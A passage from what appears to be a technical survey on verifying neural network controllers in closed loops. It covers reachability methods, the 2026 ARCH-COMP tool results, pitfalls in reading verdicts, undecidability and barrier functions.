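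where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. The method does not look inside the network, so it needs another way to bound the error between grid points. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's output can change. In the running example, the fit of degree 1 is the line -0.7x, which is perfect. But suppose the verifier knows only that neither the network nor the fit changes faster than 0.7 per unit of x. If it samples every 0.01, no point is more than 0.005 from a sample, and the difference between network and fit can change by at most 1.4 × 0.005 = 0.007 over that distance. It must therefore allow an error of 0.007 that does not exist. The grid is also expensive in high dimensions, since degree 3 in each of 12 state variables takes 4¹², or about 17 million, network evaluations.

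Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, avoid a separate network analysis by turning the network into differential equations. This works for the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth activation function. As s runs from 0 to 1, the function g(s) = σ(zs) starts at 0.5, satisfies

dg/ds = z · g(1 - g)

and ends at σ(z). For z = 2 it rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. A tool for differential equations can therefore evaluate a whole layer by running such equations for one unit of artificial time, while the plant stands still. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a hybrid system, which switches between sets of differential equations, with L + 1 modes and 2N variables. In their tests the running time grew linearly with the number of layers, whereas an alternative based on mixed-integer optimization was faster on small networks but grew exponentially with depth. The construction needs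 a differentiable activation function, so it does not apply to ReLU networks such as the running example.

### Carrying the set through the plant

The plant in the running example is linear, so an enclosure of u is all that the calculation needs. Most plants are nonlinear and move continuously between samples. The usual way to enclose their motion is a Taylor model, which consists of a polynomial p and an interval J such that

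f(x) ∈ p(x) + J for every x in the set

The polynomial keeps the dependence on x, and the interval bounds the polynomial's error. For example, the unicycle problem from the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report contains the cosine of the vehicle's heading, which starts in [2.1, 2.11]. Around the midpoint c, the linear approximation cos c - (sin c)(x - c) has an error of at most (x - c)²/2, which is at most 0.0000125 on this set. If the heading could vary by 0.5 either way, the set would be 100 times wider and the error bound would be 0.125, which is 10,000 times larger. Because the bound grows with the square of the width, a set that is already too wide widens faster.

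For a differential equation, the verifier builds the polynomial by Picard iteration, which repeatedly substitutes the current approximation into the equation and integrates. Take dx/dt = -x with x₀ in [1, 2] and a time step of 0.1. Starting from the constant x₀, two rounds give

p(t) = x₀(1 - t + t²/2)

To bound the error, the verifier picks a trial interval, [-0.0004, 0.0004], and runs the iteration once more with that interval included. The polynomial part is off by at most 2 × 0.1³/6 ≈ 0.00033, and integrating the trial interval over the step adds at most 0.1 × 0.0004 = 0.00004. The total, about 0.00037, is within the trial interval, which proves that the interval is a valid bound. If the total fell outside it, the verifier would try a wider interval or a shorter step. The resulting enclosure covers every moment of the step, and a chain of such enclosures is called a flowpipe.

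The controller's command enters as an extra variable whose derivative is zero, because the actuators hold it constant between samples. The verifier should represent that variable as a function of the state at the last sample. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, argue that tools combining Taylor models with CROWN typically convert the state set to plain intervals before analysing the network, and so lose the command's dependence on the state. Their tool, DiffReach, represents both the state and the command in the form c + Az + J, where z holds the starting state and time. To fit CROWN's output to this form, they force its upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, which makes each bound somewhat less precise but preserves the dependence.

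On a quadrotor model, interval-based sets from immrax became infinitely large in up to 95% of trials, while DiffReach produced much tighter ones. On a model of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, DiffReach's sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position variables as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. The true sets are at least as wide as that spread, so DiffReach overestimated their width by at most 37% on average.

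CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which replace the single factors of a zonotope with products of factors. A polynomial zonotope can exactly represent the curve formed by the pairs (a, a²) with a in [-1, 1]. An ordinary zonotope has to enclose the curve in a much larger region because zonotopes are convex. As with Taylor models, quantities that share a factor stay linked, and polynomial operations on the set introduce no error.

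Other functions still need an approximation, and raising the degree of a Taylor polynomial does not always help. The Taylor series for 1/(1 + x²) around zero converges only for |x| < 1, because the function becomes infinite at the complex numbers i and -i. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove that such points limit how wide a set a Taylor polynomial can cover to a given precision, whatever its degree. Chebyshev polynomials do not have this limit, because they approximate a function over a whole interval rather than around one point. For 1/(1 + 25x²) on [-1, 1] at degree 10, the Taylor enclosure was 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide. This matters for controllers that use a sigmoid to switch between modes, since a sharper switch brings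 these points closer to the real line. If the dynamics are polynomial, the two methods give identical results.

### Keeping the link across steps

Dependency error can also arise between the state variables. Suppose the true set is a square that the dynamics rotate by 45 degrees at each step. If a verifier stores only upright boxes, the sides of its box grow by a factor of √2 at each step, because it must enclose a tilted square. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the sides of the box are 16 times as long as the square's. This is called wrapping error. It does not occur in the running example, because the state has one dimension and an interval describes the set exactly.

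One solution is to store sets that can tilt, such as zonotopes. Another is to calculate over several steps at once, so that the state at step 20 is still a function of the state at step 0. The verifier then treats the loop as one long network, with a copy of the controller and the plant for each step. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this with a tool called CLIPPER. CLIPPER first computes a box for each step in turn. It then uses those boxes to place linear bounds on the nonlinear parts of both plant and network, and combines the bounds across the whole horizon. The first pass takes less computation, so CLIPPER runs the second only where the boxes fail the test.

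CLIPPER still returns each set as an axis-aligned box. Its developers think this is why CORA did better on the unicycle and robot navigation problems, in which the set rotates as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER handled the two aircraft problems, with 6 and 12 state variables, but CORA failed on both. The developers attribute CORA's failures to its set representation, which requires more computation as the number of variables and the size of the network grow.

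The four tools in the 2026 competition combine these ideas in different ways:

| Tool | Network | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds | Taylor models |
| immrax | Linear bounds | Intervals or polytopes |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models |

None of them turns the network into a hybrid system, as Verisig did, or fits Bernstein polynomials to it.

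### Splitting the set

If a set is too large to enclose tightly, the verifier can split it. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) describes the basic method, which is to split the initial set, compute the reachable sets of each piece separately, and take their union. Every starting state belongs to some piece, so the union is still an over-approximation.

Splitting [1, 2] at 1.5 narrows the first interval of the running example from [-0.2, 1.7] to [0.15, 1.35]. The state is then at most 1.94 in magnitude at step 3, and the false alarm disappears. It returns at step 4 because each piece still widens by a factor of 1.9 per step. Doubling the number of pieces delays the false alarm by about one more step. Proving safety over ten steps takes 103 equal pieces, or only one if u is kept as a function of x.

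Splitting works much better against unstable neurons. If the verifier cuts [-1, 2] at zero, each neuron is either always active or always inactive on each piece, and linear bounds become exact. Pieces can also pass the reachability test at different times. In the running example, cutting the initial set at 1.2 separates the starting states that arrive after one step from those that need two, so the verifier can prove that all of them arrive without needing a common arrival time.

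The number of pieces grows quickly with dimension. Cutting each of 12 state variables in half gives 4,096 pieces, so tools must choose where to cut. For one reachability problem, Shen and Chou reduced the computed volume from 91.9 to 27.6 with only eight pieces. On a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, 512 pieces narrowed the computed range of one coordinate of the hand's position only from 0.84 to 0.74, while simulated runs covered 0.48.

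CLIPPER uses branch and bound, the standard approach in network verification. It computes bounds for a piece, drops the piece if the bounds prove the requirement, and otherwise cuts it in two. A cut can divide the range of a state variable or fix an unstable neuron as active or inactive. CLIPPER uses gradients to estimate how much each possible cut would improve the final bound, then makes the cut with the largest estimated improvement.

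A tool that verifies a controller together with the system it controls can also split the reachable set at a later step, which isn't possible when verifying a network alone. Every run must be in one of the pieces at that step, so verifying each piece completes the proof. Akinwande and colleagues compared this with splitting only the initial set, using 96 pieces in both cases. On two problems, allowing later splits made the final set 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller and took 15% to 25% more computing time.

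### Working backwards

A verifier can also work backward from the unsafe set or the target to compute which states lead there. Bak and Tran did this for ACAS Xu, starting from collision states. The computed set does not depend on the initial set, so it has many uses. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, suggest checking the system's current state against it.

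With disturbances there are two kinds of backward set. The "may" set contains the states from which at least one sequence of disturbances leads to the given set, and the "must" set contains those from which every sequence does. For the target |x| ≤ 0.6 in the running example, they are:

| One step before the target | No noise | Noise in [-0.6, 0.6] |
|---|---|---|
| May set | [-1.2, 1.2] | [-2.4, 2.4] |
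| Must set | [-1.2, 1.2] | {0} |

With noise, only a state of zero is certain to be in the target one step later, but any state with magnitude up to 2.4 might be.

A safety proof shows that the may set of the unsafe set contains no starting state. Leaving out a dangerous state could make the proof wrong, so the computed may set must be an over-approximation. In the noisy running example, only states with |x| ≥ 4.8 can become unsafe in one step. These lie outside the operating range of [-4, 4], so no state in that range can be unsafe at the next step.

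A reachability proof uses the must set of the target and shows that it contains every starting state. Over-approximating the must set is unsound. Without noise, the true must set one step before the target is [-1.2, 1.2]. Suppose a tool returned the valid over-approximation [-2, 2]. It contains every start in [1, 2], so the proof would wrongly show that they all reach the target in one step, when a start at 2 goes to 1 and misses it. The tool must therefore compute an under-approximation, a set that contains only states certain to reach the target, even if it leaves out some of them.

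Over-approximations of backward sets are hard to compute because a network has no simple inverse, and many states can produce the same command. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) first finds the region of states from which some permitted command would lead to the target, and then uses linear bounds on the network to discard states where the network would not give such a command. This region can be large, which makes the bounds loose, so the method splits it into smaller parts, using random samples to estimate where the true set lies. Rober and colleagues found that splitting only this region leaves an error that further splitting cannot remove, so they also split the target.

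Akinwande and colleagues instead start from the whole operating range and find the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the loop can reach the given set. This gives a smaller box, on which tighter bounds hold for the network and the plant, so they repeat the calculation on that box until it barely shrinks. On a six-variable aircraft problem, repeating the calculation made the final set about 200 times smaller.

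An under-approximation of the backward reachable set can be found by guessing a box and checking it with a forward calculation. If an over-approximation of the states reachable from the box in one step lies inside the target, every state in the box must reach the target. One version gradually shrinks an over-approximation of the backward reachable set until it passes this check. Another tests sample points and looks for a large box among those that succeed. The proof comes from the forward check, so a bad choice of samples cannot make the result unsound. However, an imprecise forward check can reject valid boxes. In the noise-free running example, exact propagation accepts boxes up to [-1.2, 1.2], but interval arithmetic multiplies the width by 1.9 and accepts none larger than about [-0.316, 0.316].

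Zhang and Xu compute exact forward and backward reachable sets from the set of all pairs of a starting state and the state several steps later. For one step of the noise-free running example, these are the pairs (x, 0.5x). Restricting the first entry to [1, 2] gives the forward set [0.5, 1], and restricting the second to [-0.6, 0.6] gives the backward set [-1.2, 1.2]. They treat only loops without disturbances in which a ReLU network also represents the plant. If that network approximates a physical system, the sets are exact only for the approximation.

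Some authors use "backward reachable set" for the states from which a suitable command exists, whether or not the network would choose it. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) under-approximate such sets along a planned path and train a network to steer from each set into the next. The sets show that the task is possible, but not that the trained network performs it. For the network itself, they give a statistical guarantee.

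### Joining forward and backward passes

Forward errors build up over the horizon, and so do backward errors. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, proposed limiting both by meeting in the middle. They called the strategy FaBRe, and a fuller version published two months later is called FaBRIC. It divides a horizon of N steps into F forward steps and B backward steps, and the two computations meet at step F:

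- To prove arrival, the forward set at step F must lie inside an under-approximation of the must set B steps before the target.
- To prove safety, none of the forward sets up to step F may overlap the unsafe set. The forward set at step F must also not overlap an over-approximation of the states that may become unsafe within the remaining B steps.

In the noise-free running example with F = B = 1, the forward set is [0.5, 1] and the backward set is [-1.2, 1.2]. The first lies inside the second, so every run is in the target at step 2.

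The original FaBRe paper defined only one kind of backward set, the must set, and used it for both proofs. When there are disturbances, the must set is too small to prove safety. In the noisy running example, a state of 5 leads to a state between 1.9 and 3.1, which may or may not be unsafe. The must set of the unsafe set therefore excludes 5, and a safety proof based on that set would miss this possible violation. FaBRIC uses the may set for safety instead.

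Backward steps take more computation than forward ones because each candidate under-approximation needs its own forward check. Akinwande and colleagues therefore used backward analysis for at most a quarter of the horizon. Combining the two made the unicycle proofs four to seven times faster than using forward analysis alone, but slowed an easier problem. Backward analysis also needs separate runs for arrival and safety, whereas one forward run serves both.

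## Judging a reachability verdict

In their report on the 2026 competition, Sasaki and colleagues label a proved requirement "verified", a disproved one "falsified" and an undecided one "unknown". Readers can easily infer too much from any of these verdicts, and the competition contains examples of most of these mistakes.

Four tools took part and ran on the same hardware. Each of the 12 problems has a time limit, and the limits given in seconds range from 0.4 to 40. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

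### Results of the 2026 competition

The table gives the time each tool took to verify eight of the problem instances, or its verdict if it did not verify them.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | falsified | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 s | – | 825 s |
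| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Navigation, ordinary controller | 412 s | 135 s | – | not verified |
| Navigation, set-trained controller | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Cart-pole | 227 s, smaller starting set | unknown | – | – |

A dash means that the tool's results have no entry, either because nobody tried the problem or because an attempt failed. For example, JuliaReach's failure on the ordinary navigation controller appears only in the text, not in its results table. CROWN-Reach's "unknown" for the cart-pole is listed under "Balancing", which is presumably the same problem.

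On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach took almost an hour because it split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a starting set that is 1% as wide in each of six dimensions and so has a trillionth of the volume.

No tool proved the full docking problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of the state. That is probably only part of the explanation, since JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft obeys the same limit when the range of starting velocities is halved. The full starting set includes a spacecraft at a distance of 99 moving at a speed of 0.396, where the limit is 0.403. The initial margin is under 2%, so even a small overestimate of the reachable speeds makes the test fail. Halving the velocities lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198, which excludes the hardest cases.

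In the cart-pole problem, a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. It acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so excess can build up over 500 control periods, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. The target is also narrow, since the position, angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero from 8 seconds on. CORA proved this for a starting set with 40% of the original width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the original volume.

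The tools have not solved more problems since the previous edition. JuliaReach has become notably faster, but the other three returning tools take about as long as before. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 problems and hardware, and all four tools gave the same verdicts then. JuliaReach's developers have since reworked its Taylor-model libraries, and its proof for the double pendulum now takes 14 minutes, down from 40. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but not in 2026, though other tools settled every problem it did. Between 2024 and 2025, the returning tools gained only one verified instance.

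These times are also close to a best case. In *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, Holzinger and Ladner (2026) found the results of all four tools repeatable, but they point out that participants usually know the problems in advance and can tune their tools, while outside users mostly run the default settings. For instance, JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 0.000000001 on the pendulums to 0.5 on docking.

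### When "unknown" comes from excess

CORA's "unknown" on the double pendulum is little evidence against the controller, because CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved that it meets the requirement. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 225 boxes, and JuliaReach split it into 72. Even when no other tool has settled a problem, some signs can suggest that the computed sets are at fault.

The clearest sign is that the sets keep widening while simulated runs stay together. This happened with interval arithmetic in the running example and with CORA on docking, where the simulations looked stable but the reachable set "explodes over time".

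In the worst case, the computed sets become infinitely large. Shen and Chou tested their quadrotor controller over horizons five times longer than in their main experiments, and 42% of the runs ended with infinite sets. Splitting the ranges of the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced this to 24%, and reduced the median volume of the computed sets from 18.6 to 6.2 times the volume that simulations covered. But these medians leave out the runs with infinite sets, so they make the method look better than it is. Readers may want to check whether a reported average includes the failed runs.

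Splitting can also help diagnose an overlap with the unsafe set. If the overlap shrinks steadily as the pieces get smaller, excess is the likely cause. If one region keeps overlapping however finely it is split, the loop may be unsafe there, or safe by only a very small margin. That region is the best place to start searching for a violating run.

### Training controllers that are easier to verify

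Changing the controller can also reduce excess. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but their developers trained one by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with sets. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the other, but CROWN-Reach verified it only six times faster.

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At each training step, they take all states within a small distance of the current one, pass the whole set through the network, and penalize the width of the resulting set of commands. They could verify the resulting controllers for input perturbations up to nine times larger than with other training methods. Training against individual worst-case perturbations, the more common approach, did not improve the provable performance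 over ordinary training.

The controllers that Wendl and colleagues trained with CORA's zonotopes can also be easier for other tools to verify. CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV all verified the set-trained navigation controller, while only CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the ordinary one.

Set-based training tends to make controllers more cautious. Suppose it reduced the gain in the running example from 0.7 to 0.4. Interval arithmetic would then widen the set by a factor of 1.6 per step instead of 1.9, but the loop would become x' = 0.8x, and a trajectory starting at 2 would take six steps to reach the target instead of two. Wendl and colleagues saw the same effect in a simple quadrotor, which reached its goal later and at lower speed. On the navigation task, the faster version of their method took 4.35 seconds per ten rounds of training, compared with 2.35 for ordinary training. The trained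 controller still needs verifying, because the training provides no guarantees.

Shen and Chou penalize the size of the closed loop's reachable sets over several steps, not just the range of commands, because a strong command can pull states together. Early in training the sets can be so large that the penalty is useless, so Shen and Chou start with a horizon of one step and lengthen it gradually. Their controllers performed slightly worse than ordinary ones but had much tighter reachable sets. *Verification in the Loop* (2021) had already run a reachability tool, ReachNN, during training.

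Large networks are harder to verify because over-approximation builds up in every layer. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) deals with robot controllers that work from camera images. Its method passes the image information through a small bottleneck and applies set-based training only to a small network behind it. The sets therefore describe uncertainty at the bottleneck, not in the image.

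### What a "verified" result covers

A proof holds only for the starting set that the verifier used. CORA's cart-pole result is listed as verified in its table, with an asterisk because the starting set was smaller than the official one. The official sets can also be narrow. The quadrotor's position and velocity components can start anywhere between -0.4 and 0.4, but its angles and rotation rates all start at exactly zero, so even CORA's full proof doesn't cover a quadrotor that starts with a slight tilt.

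The model a tool analyzes may also differ from the stated problem. In the single pendulum problem, the controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and the angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this. In immrax's version, which doesn't hold the control input constant between samples, a run from the upper corner of the starting set is still outside the required range at 0.5 seconds. Both verdicts can be right because they apply to different models. But if such a small change in timing reverses the verdict, the safety margin is small, and an engineer should be careful about applying the proof to hardware with a different control period.

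A simplification is harder to notice when it makes the proof easier. VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system in the competition, advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can respond with different accelerations. The requirement covers every possible choice of acceleration, but the organizers let tools assume that the pilot always picks the middle one, or always picks the worst one, which brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. For an initial climb rate of -22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system with the middle acceleration but falsified it with the worst one, so the full requirement is false at this climb rate. JuliaReach tried only the middle acceleration, so its results show only "verified".

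Even a proof for the acceleration that is worst over the next second would not prove the full requirement. That acceleration may not be the worst over ten seconds, because it affects which advisories the pilot gets later.

JuliaReach also simplified the unicycle problem by treating the small disturbance to the vehicle's acceleration as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover disturbances that vary during the run.

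A proof's time horizon can be too short to support the claim that people draw from the proof. In the cruise control problem, the car ahead is travelling at about 32 metres per second when it starts to brake at roughly 2 metres per second squared. When the proof ends five seconds later, that car is still moving at about 23 metres per second. The proof covers only the beginning of the manoeuvre, so the following car could still get too close before both cars stop.

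Rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic can undermine a proof. *ARCH-COMP24 Nonlinear Dynamics* (Geretti, 2024) describes the tool Ariadne as controlling rounding in every operation. *ARCH-COMP21 Nonlinear Dynamics* (Geretti et al., 2021) stated that CORA did not consider rounding errors, since its main purpose was to try out new algorithms quickly. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), the network verifier PyRAT has a mode that always rounds in the pessimistic direction, but this mode runs only on ordinary processors and users can switch it off for speed.

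These errors are usually tiny, but they can grow over a long horizon. Interval arithmetic on the running example multiplies every error by 1.9 per step, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶ exceeds 1 after 58 steps. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023), enclosing one run over 1,000 steps required at least 163 bits of precision, about three times what double precision provides.

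Rounding error also enters through the deployed controller, whose outputs differ slightly from those of the ideal network. Szász and colleagues stress that more precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help with this. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution, because it allows a firm bound on the rounding error. A verifier could then enlarge the set of commands by that bound, as it would for any other disturbance.

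### What a "falsified" result shows

A single violating run is enough to falsify a requirement, so tools often reach this verdict quickly, but it doesn't show how many starting states fail. On the double pendulum's "more robust" controller, JuliaReach started from the highest value of every state variable and found a violation within 18 control periods. This controller has a stricter requirement than the "less robust" one that other tools verified. Every state variable must stay between -1.5 and 1.5 instead of between -1.7 and 2, so the different verdicts don't show that the "more robust" controller is worse.

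How a tool confirmed the violating run also matters. CORA and JuliaReach recompute the run with guaranteed bounds, while CROWN-Reach falsified the VerticalCAS instances by random simulation alone. CORA falsified the same five instances, so there is little reason to doubt CROWN-Reach's verdicts.

It is unclear whether immrax verified or falsified the attitude control problem, in which the tools check whether a rotating body avoids an unsafe set for three seconds. The other three tools verified that it does. immrax's results table in the competition report lists the problem as falsified, but in the text its developers write that they verified it. The 2025 report has the same contradiction, and its general discussion refers to counterexamples from immrax. The problem description may have caused the confusion, because it says that the system should not reach the unsafe set, then adds that the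 aim is to show that this specification does not hold. Without a violating run to check, it would be wrong to cite immrax's result as either a verification or a falsification.

### A checklist for reading a claim

1. Find the starting set and compare its width in each dimension with the range expected in operation. Look for variables fixed at a single value.
2. Write the requirement as a formula. Check whether the system must be in the target at some time or at one exact time, and how long it must avoid the unsafe set.
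3. Convert the horizon into control periods, and ask what the system is still doing when the proof ends.
4. Compare the verified loop with the real one, including the hold between samples, the conversions around the network, and any human choices. Disturbances should be free to vary during the run.
5. Check that the proof covers the time between samples, if the requirement does.
6. Ask whether the verifier accounts for its own rounding and whether that setting was on. Then ask who has bounded the rounding in the deployed controller.
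7. If the verdict is "unknown", plot the computed sets against simulated runs, then try splitting the starting set or using another tool.
8. If the verdict is "falsified", ask for the violating run and replay it on the loop that will be deployed.
9. Rerun the code, and see whether the verdict survives the default settings or a slightly larger starting set.

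## Proving safety for unlimited time

A proof over a fixed horizon does not cover later steps. Suppose the controller in the running example were weaker, with u = -0.19x. The noise-free loop would be x' = 1.01x, and a run that starts at 2 would reach 2.98 after 40 steps and 3.01 after 41. A verifier could correctly prove this loop safe for 40 steps, although it becomes unsafe one step later.

Extending the horizon still leaves the time beyond it unverified, and computed sets often become looser as the horizon grows. Many systems also have no natural end time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that the safety of a cruise control system must not depend on the length of the trip. CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in 2026, still solves problems with a fixed number of steps.

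Induction on an invariant set, such as [-2, 2] in the running example, avoids this problem. If the set contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe forever, and a reachability tool has to compute only one step to check that no run leaves the set.

The set of all states that are not unsafe is usually too large to be inductive. In cruise control, it contains every state in which the distance to the car in front is positive. A car that is 10 metres behind and closing at 20 metres per second is in this set, but if it can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop closing. The inductive set must therefore limit the closing speed at each distance. Finding such a set is usually the hard part of the proof.

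### Why no algorithm settles every case

No algorithm can decide for every loop whether it stays safe forever, even if we consider only very simple loops. A map is piecewise affine if it divides the state space into finitely many flat-sided regions and applies a linear formula plus a constant on each. Every ReLU network is piecewise affine, and so is the loop it forms with a linear plant.

Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon first proved, in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (1994), that repeatedly applying a piecewise-linear map of two variables can carry out any computation. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, none can decide whether an arbitrary map of this kind ever reaches a given state. For one variable, the question was still open even for maps with only two pieces, according to *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023).

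Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove directly that reachability is undecidable for systems with neural network controllers. They start from a two-counter machine, a minimal computer with two whole-number counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. These machines can carry out any computation, so whether they halt is undecidable.

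The state of the control loop consists of the current line number p and the two counters. The network computes the machine's next state, and the plant simply copies the network's output. A few ReLU neurons are enough for each instruction. For whole numbers, the expression

a = ReLU(p - k + 1) - 2 ReLU(p - k) + ReLU(p - k - 1)

is 1 if p = k and 0 otherwise, so it detects whether the machine is at line k. To add one to a counter c at that line, the network outputs c + a. To subtract one, it outputs ReLU(c - a). For a jump, it uses ReLU(a - c), which is 1 only if the machine is at line k and c is zero. The loop reaches the final line number if and only if the machine halts. Schilling and Zimmermann need only three state variables, six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state.

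*On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability for piecewise affine systems* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) compares reachability over unlimited time with two easier versions of the problem. The results in the table are for continuous maps with at least two variables.

| Question | Unlimited time | At most T steps | Unlimited time, state rounded at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
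| Does some start reach the region? | Undecidable | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Do all starts reach the region? | Undecidable | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

A system is safe if no starting state reaches the unsafe region, so safety is the negation of the question in the top row. The problems in the other two columns are decidable, but every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case. Rounding does not make safety decidable for real controllers, because the computer rounds only its own numbers, not the state of the physical plant.

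If a loop with a ReLU controller and a linear plant is unsafe, a program can detect this in finite time by computing the exact reachable sets one step at a time and stopping when one overlaps the unsafe set. If the loop is safe, the program may run forever. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a wider class of plants, including plants that switch between several linear maps.

Although the general problem is undecidable, a particular loop can still be proved safe, as the running example shows. Reachability is also decidable for some restricted classes of maps. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (Varonka and Watanabe, 2025) proves this in two dimensions for the maps that compute optimal values in planning problems.

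### Barrier functions

A barrier function describes an inductive set by a formula. The idea dates from 2004, when Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed using a function's zero level set to separate the unsafe region from all trajectories. For a discrete-time loop x' = g(x, w), a function B is a barrier if:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
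2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x, w)) ≤ 0 for every allowed disturbance w.

These conditions imply safety by induction. By condition 1, B is at most zero at step 0. If B is at most zero at step t, then by condition 3 it is at most zero at step t + 1. So B is at most zero at every step, and by condition 2 the system never reaches an unsafe state.

In the running example, B(x) = |x| - 2 is a barrier. It is at most 0 on the initial set [1, 2] and at least 1 where |x| ≥ 3. If |x| ≤ 2, the next state without noise has absolute value at most 1, so B is at most -1 there. With noise in [-0.6, 0.6], the next state has absolute value at most 1.6, so B is at most -0.4. The same function therefore proves safety in both cases, and would still do so for noise of absolute value up to 1.

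Some papers require B never to increase, which makes it easier to search for B by optimization. But this condition can rule out functions that would prove safety. In the noisy example, a state of 0 can move to 0.6, which raises B from -2 to -1.4, although the state is still well inside the barrier. A common compromise is to require B(g(x, w)) ≤ γB(x) for some γ between 0 and 1. The example satisfies this with γ = 0.5, because B at the next step is at most 0.5B(x) - 0.4.

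In continuous time there is no next step, so condition 3 becomes a condition on the rate at which B changes. If the loop follows dx/dt = f(x), this rate is ∇B(x) · f(x), where ∇B is the gradient of B. One version of the condition requires the rate to be negative wherever B(x) = 0. To become unsafe, a trajectory would have to cross from B(x) = 0 to positive values of B. B could not be falling at the moment of crossing, so the condition rules this out.

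The rate dB/dt must be strictly negative where B = 0, because a rate of zero can let the state cross the boundary. For example, take B(x) = x³ and a state that moves at dx/dt = 1. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so dB/dt is zero, yet the state passes from negative to positive values. Another version of the condition requires dB/dt ≤ -αB wherever B ≤ 0, with α a positive constant. B may then rise inside the set, but the limit on how fast it can rise shrinks to zero as B approaches zero. If a trajectory starts with B below zero, B(t) stays at or below B(0)e⁻ᵅᵗ, which is always negative.

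Neither form fits a digital controller perfectly, because the continuous-time conditions do not account for the hold between samples and the discrete-time conditions cover only the sampling instants. To cover the time between samples, one can compute the flowpipe over one control period from all states with B ≤ 0 and check that it does not touch the unsafe set.

### Learning a barrier from counterexamples

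Prajna and Jadbabaie's approach originally relied on polynomials. If the dynamics are polynomial too, an optimization method called sum-of-squares programming can search for a suitable B by writing the required expressions as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Neural network controllers are not polynomial, so researchers now often train a second neural network to serve as the barrier. The usual procedure alternates between a learner and a verifier:

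1. The learner trains a candidate B to meet the conditions at a set of sampled states.
2. The verifier searches the whole state space for a state that violates one of them.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the training data and trains again. If the verifier proves that there is none, B is a barrier.

The training can be as informal as one likes, because the guarantee comes entirely from the verifier's final check.

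In the noisy running example, suppose the learner tries candidates of the form B(x) = max(a - x, x - b), which is at most zero exactly when x is in [a, b]. It starts with the initial set, so a = 1 and b = 2. The verifier finds a step from 1 to -0.1, outside the interval. The learner lowers a to -0.1, and the verifier finds a step from there to -0.65. The next two rounds give -0.925 and -1.0625. Each round halves the distance to -1.2, so the procedure never finishes.

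If the learner instead overshoots to a = -1.5, the lowest possible next state is -1.35 and the check succeeds. This is one reason to train for a margin, so that the candidate meets each condition with room to spare. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses margins when it trains the network to separate safe states from unsafe ones, and adds the condition on the rate of change only after that.

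### Checking a barrier when everything is a network

In discrete time, the verifier has to show that B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0 for every state x with B(x) ≤ 0. Computing B(f(x, π(x))) means applying the controller π, the plant f and the barrier B in turn.

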